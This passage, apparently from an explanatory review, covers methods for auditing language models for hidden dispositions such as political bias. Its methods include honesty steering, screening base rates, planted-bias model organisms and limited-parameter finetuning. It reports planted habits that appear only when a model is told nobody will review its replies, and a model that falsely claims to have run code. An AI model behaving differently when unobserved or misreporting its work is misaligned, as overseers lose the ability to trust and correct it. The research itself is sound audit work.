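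When one tool altered the models' internal states to encourage honesty, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent, because the models often produced false confessions and the investigator pursued those instead of the real faults. A confession of political bias from a model under pressure should therefore be treated with as much suspicion as a denial.

False alarms matter more when the thing being sought is rare. If h is the share of real cases that a method finds, f is its false alarm rate and π is how common real cases are, then the share of alarms that are correct is

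hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)]

When GPT-4.1 screens responses for a known kind of manipulation, its hit rate h is 0.88 and its false-alarm rate f is 0.10. If half of the responses are manipulative, 90 percent of its flags are correct. That share drops to 32 percent if 5 percent of the responses are manipulative, and to 8 percent if 1 percent are. The same arithmetic applies to screening neutral answers for concealed opinions.

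Repeating an audit raises the chance of a false alarm if any single alarm counts. The auditor in *Distill to Detect* (2026) reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25 percent of its sessions, although the researchers had not planted one. If the sessions were independent, five of them would produce that alarm at least once 76 percent of the time. The paper therefore counts how many sessions reach the same conclusion. It also allows that a spurious finding may reflect a harmless tendency of the original model. All tests that use planted dispositions have this limit, because researchers don't know every tendency the model had before they changed it.

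An auditor should also be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. *How to train your model organism*, an October 2026 study of planted demographic biases in medical answers, lets its auditor answer "biased", "clean" or "inconclusive".

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives its auditor ten observations to start with: three show the bias, two show the same case with the demographic detail swapped, and five are ordinary questions. It matches the groups for accuracy so that the auditor cannot find the bias just by studying the wrong answers.

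A little extra training may reveal a hidden disposition that questioning misses. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, that appeared only when the system prompt said nobody would review its replies. The researchers could not tell the two models apart with any of ten prompting techniques. They then trained both on blatant examples of the habit, changing only a small fraction of their parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit picked it up more readily.

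The score is the level of the habit after this restricted training divided by the level after unrestricted training. It also worked on a habit that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B's occasional false claims to have run code. With 5 percent of the trainable parameters free to change, the score for that habit was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two habits that an extensive search had not found in the model.

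A researcher could adapt this to politics by training two copies of a neutral-sounding model, one on left-leaning answers and one on right-leaning answers, and comparing how readily each copy learns. If one copy learned faster, that would not prove a hidden leaning, because the model may have already read more of that side's arguments. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a tendency or reports a false one. The method also requires examples of whatever tendency the auditor suspects.

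### Is there a single disposition to find?

All of these methods assume that a model has a tendency stable enough to find. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt this and describe political bias as "not a fixed point on an ideological scale but a response profile". On their version of the Political Compass, which runs from −2 (left) to 2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.26 by default and 0.73 when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The average is about −0.27, a mildly left-wing position that the model took in neither case.

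Other results support the sceptics. In Contreras's questionnaire, the 25 models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07. GPT-4o favoured GPT, but one sentence made it favour a competitor instead. If a lean reverses that easily, it seems odd to say that the model was hiding it.

The usual reply is that a disposition only has to be useful for prediction. Ye and colleagues, for example, argue that measuring systematic patterns in a model's responses has practical value whatever the model is like inside. A tendency can also depend on circumstances and still be real. "Agrees with whoever is asking" describes a disposition, and for some models it predicts more than "leans left" does.

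Only some leans pass this test. The gender and race effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found pointed the same way in hiring, lending and admissions, so a result from one task would have predicted the direction in the others. They counted 43 results without an exception, but this is somewhat weaker evidence than the count suggests, because several results are versions of the same attribute in the same model, and all three tasks involve a yes-or-no decision about a written profile. Preferences for fluent English or a formal tone did not carry over consistently. Political leanings have a weaker record. In Barmettler's Swiss study, a model's position on a general questionnaire did not predict which side it took in real referenda.

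The sceptics are right that a single score, taken with one kind of user, does not measure a model's politics, but their evidence doesn't rule out a lasting lean. When the user was a conservative Republican, GPT-4o's score on the same test moved from −1.12 to −0.50, which is closer to the user's politics but still on the left.

The charge of evasion should also be tested by prediction, since it concerns how a model behaves and not what it privately believes. To support the charge, a lean measured in one task should predict which side the model favours when it edits articles, summarises debates and advises users of different politics.
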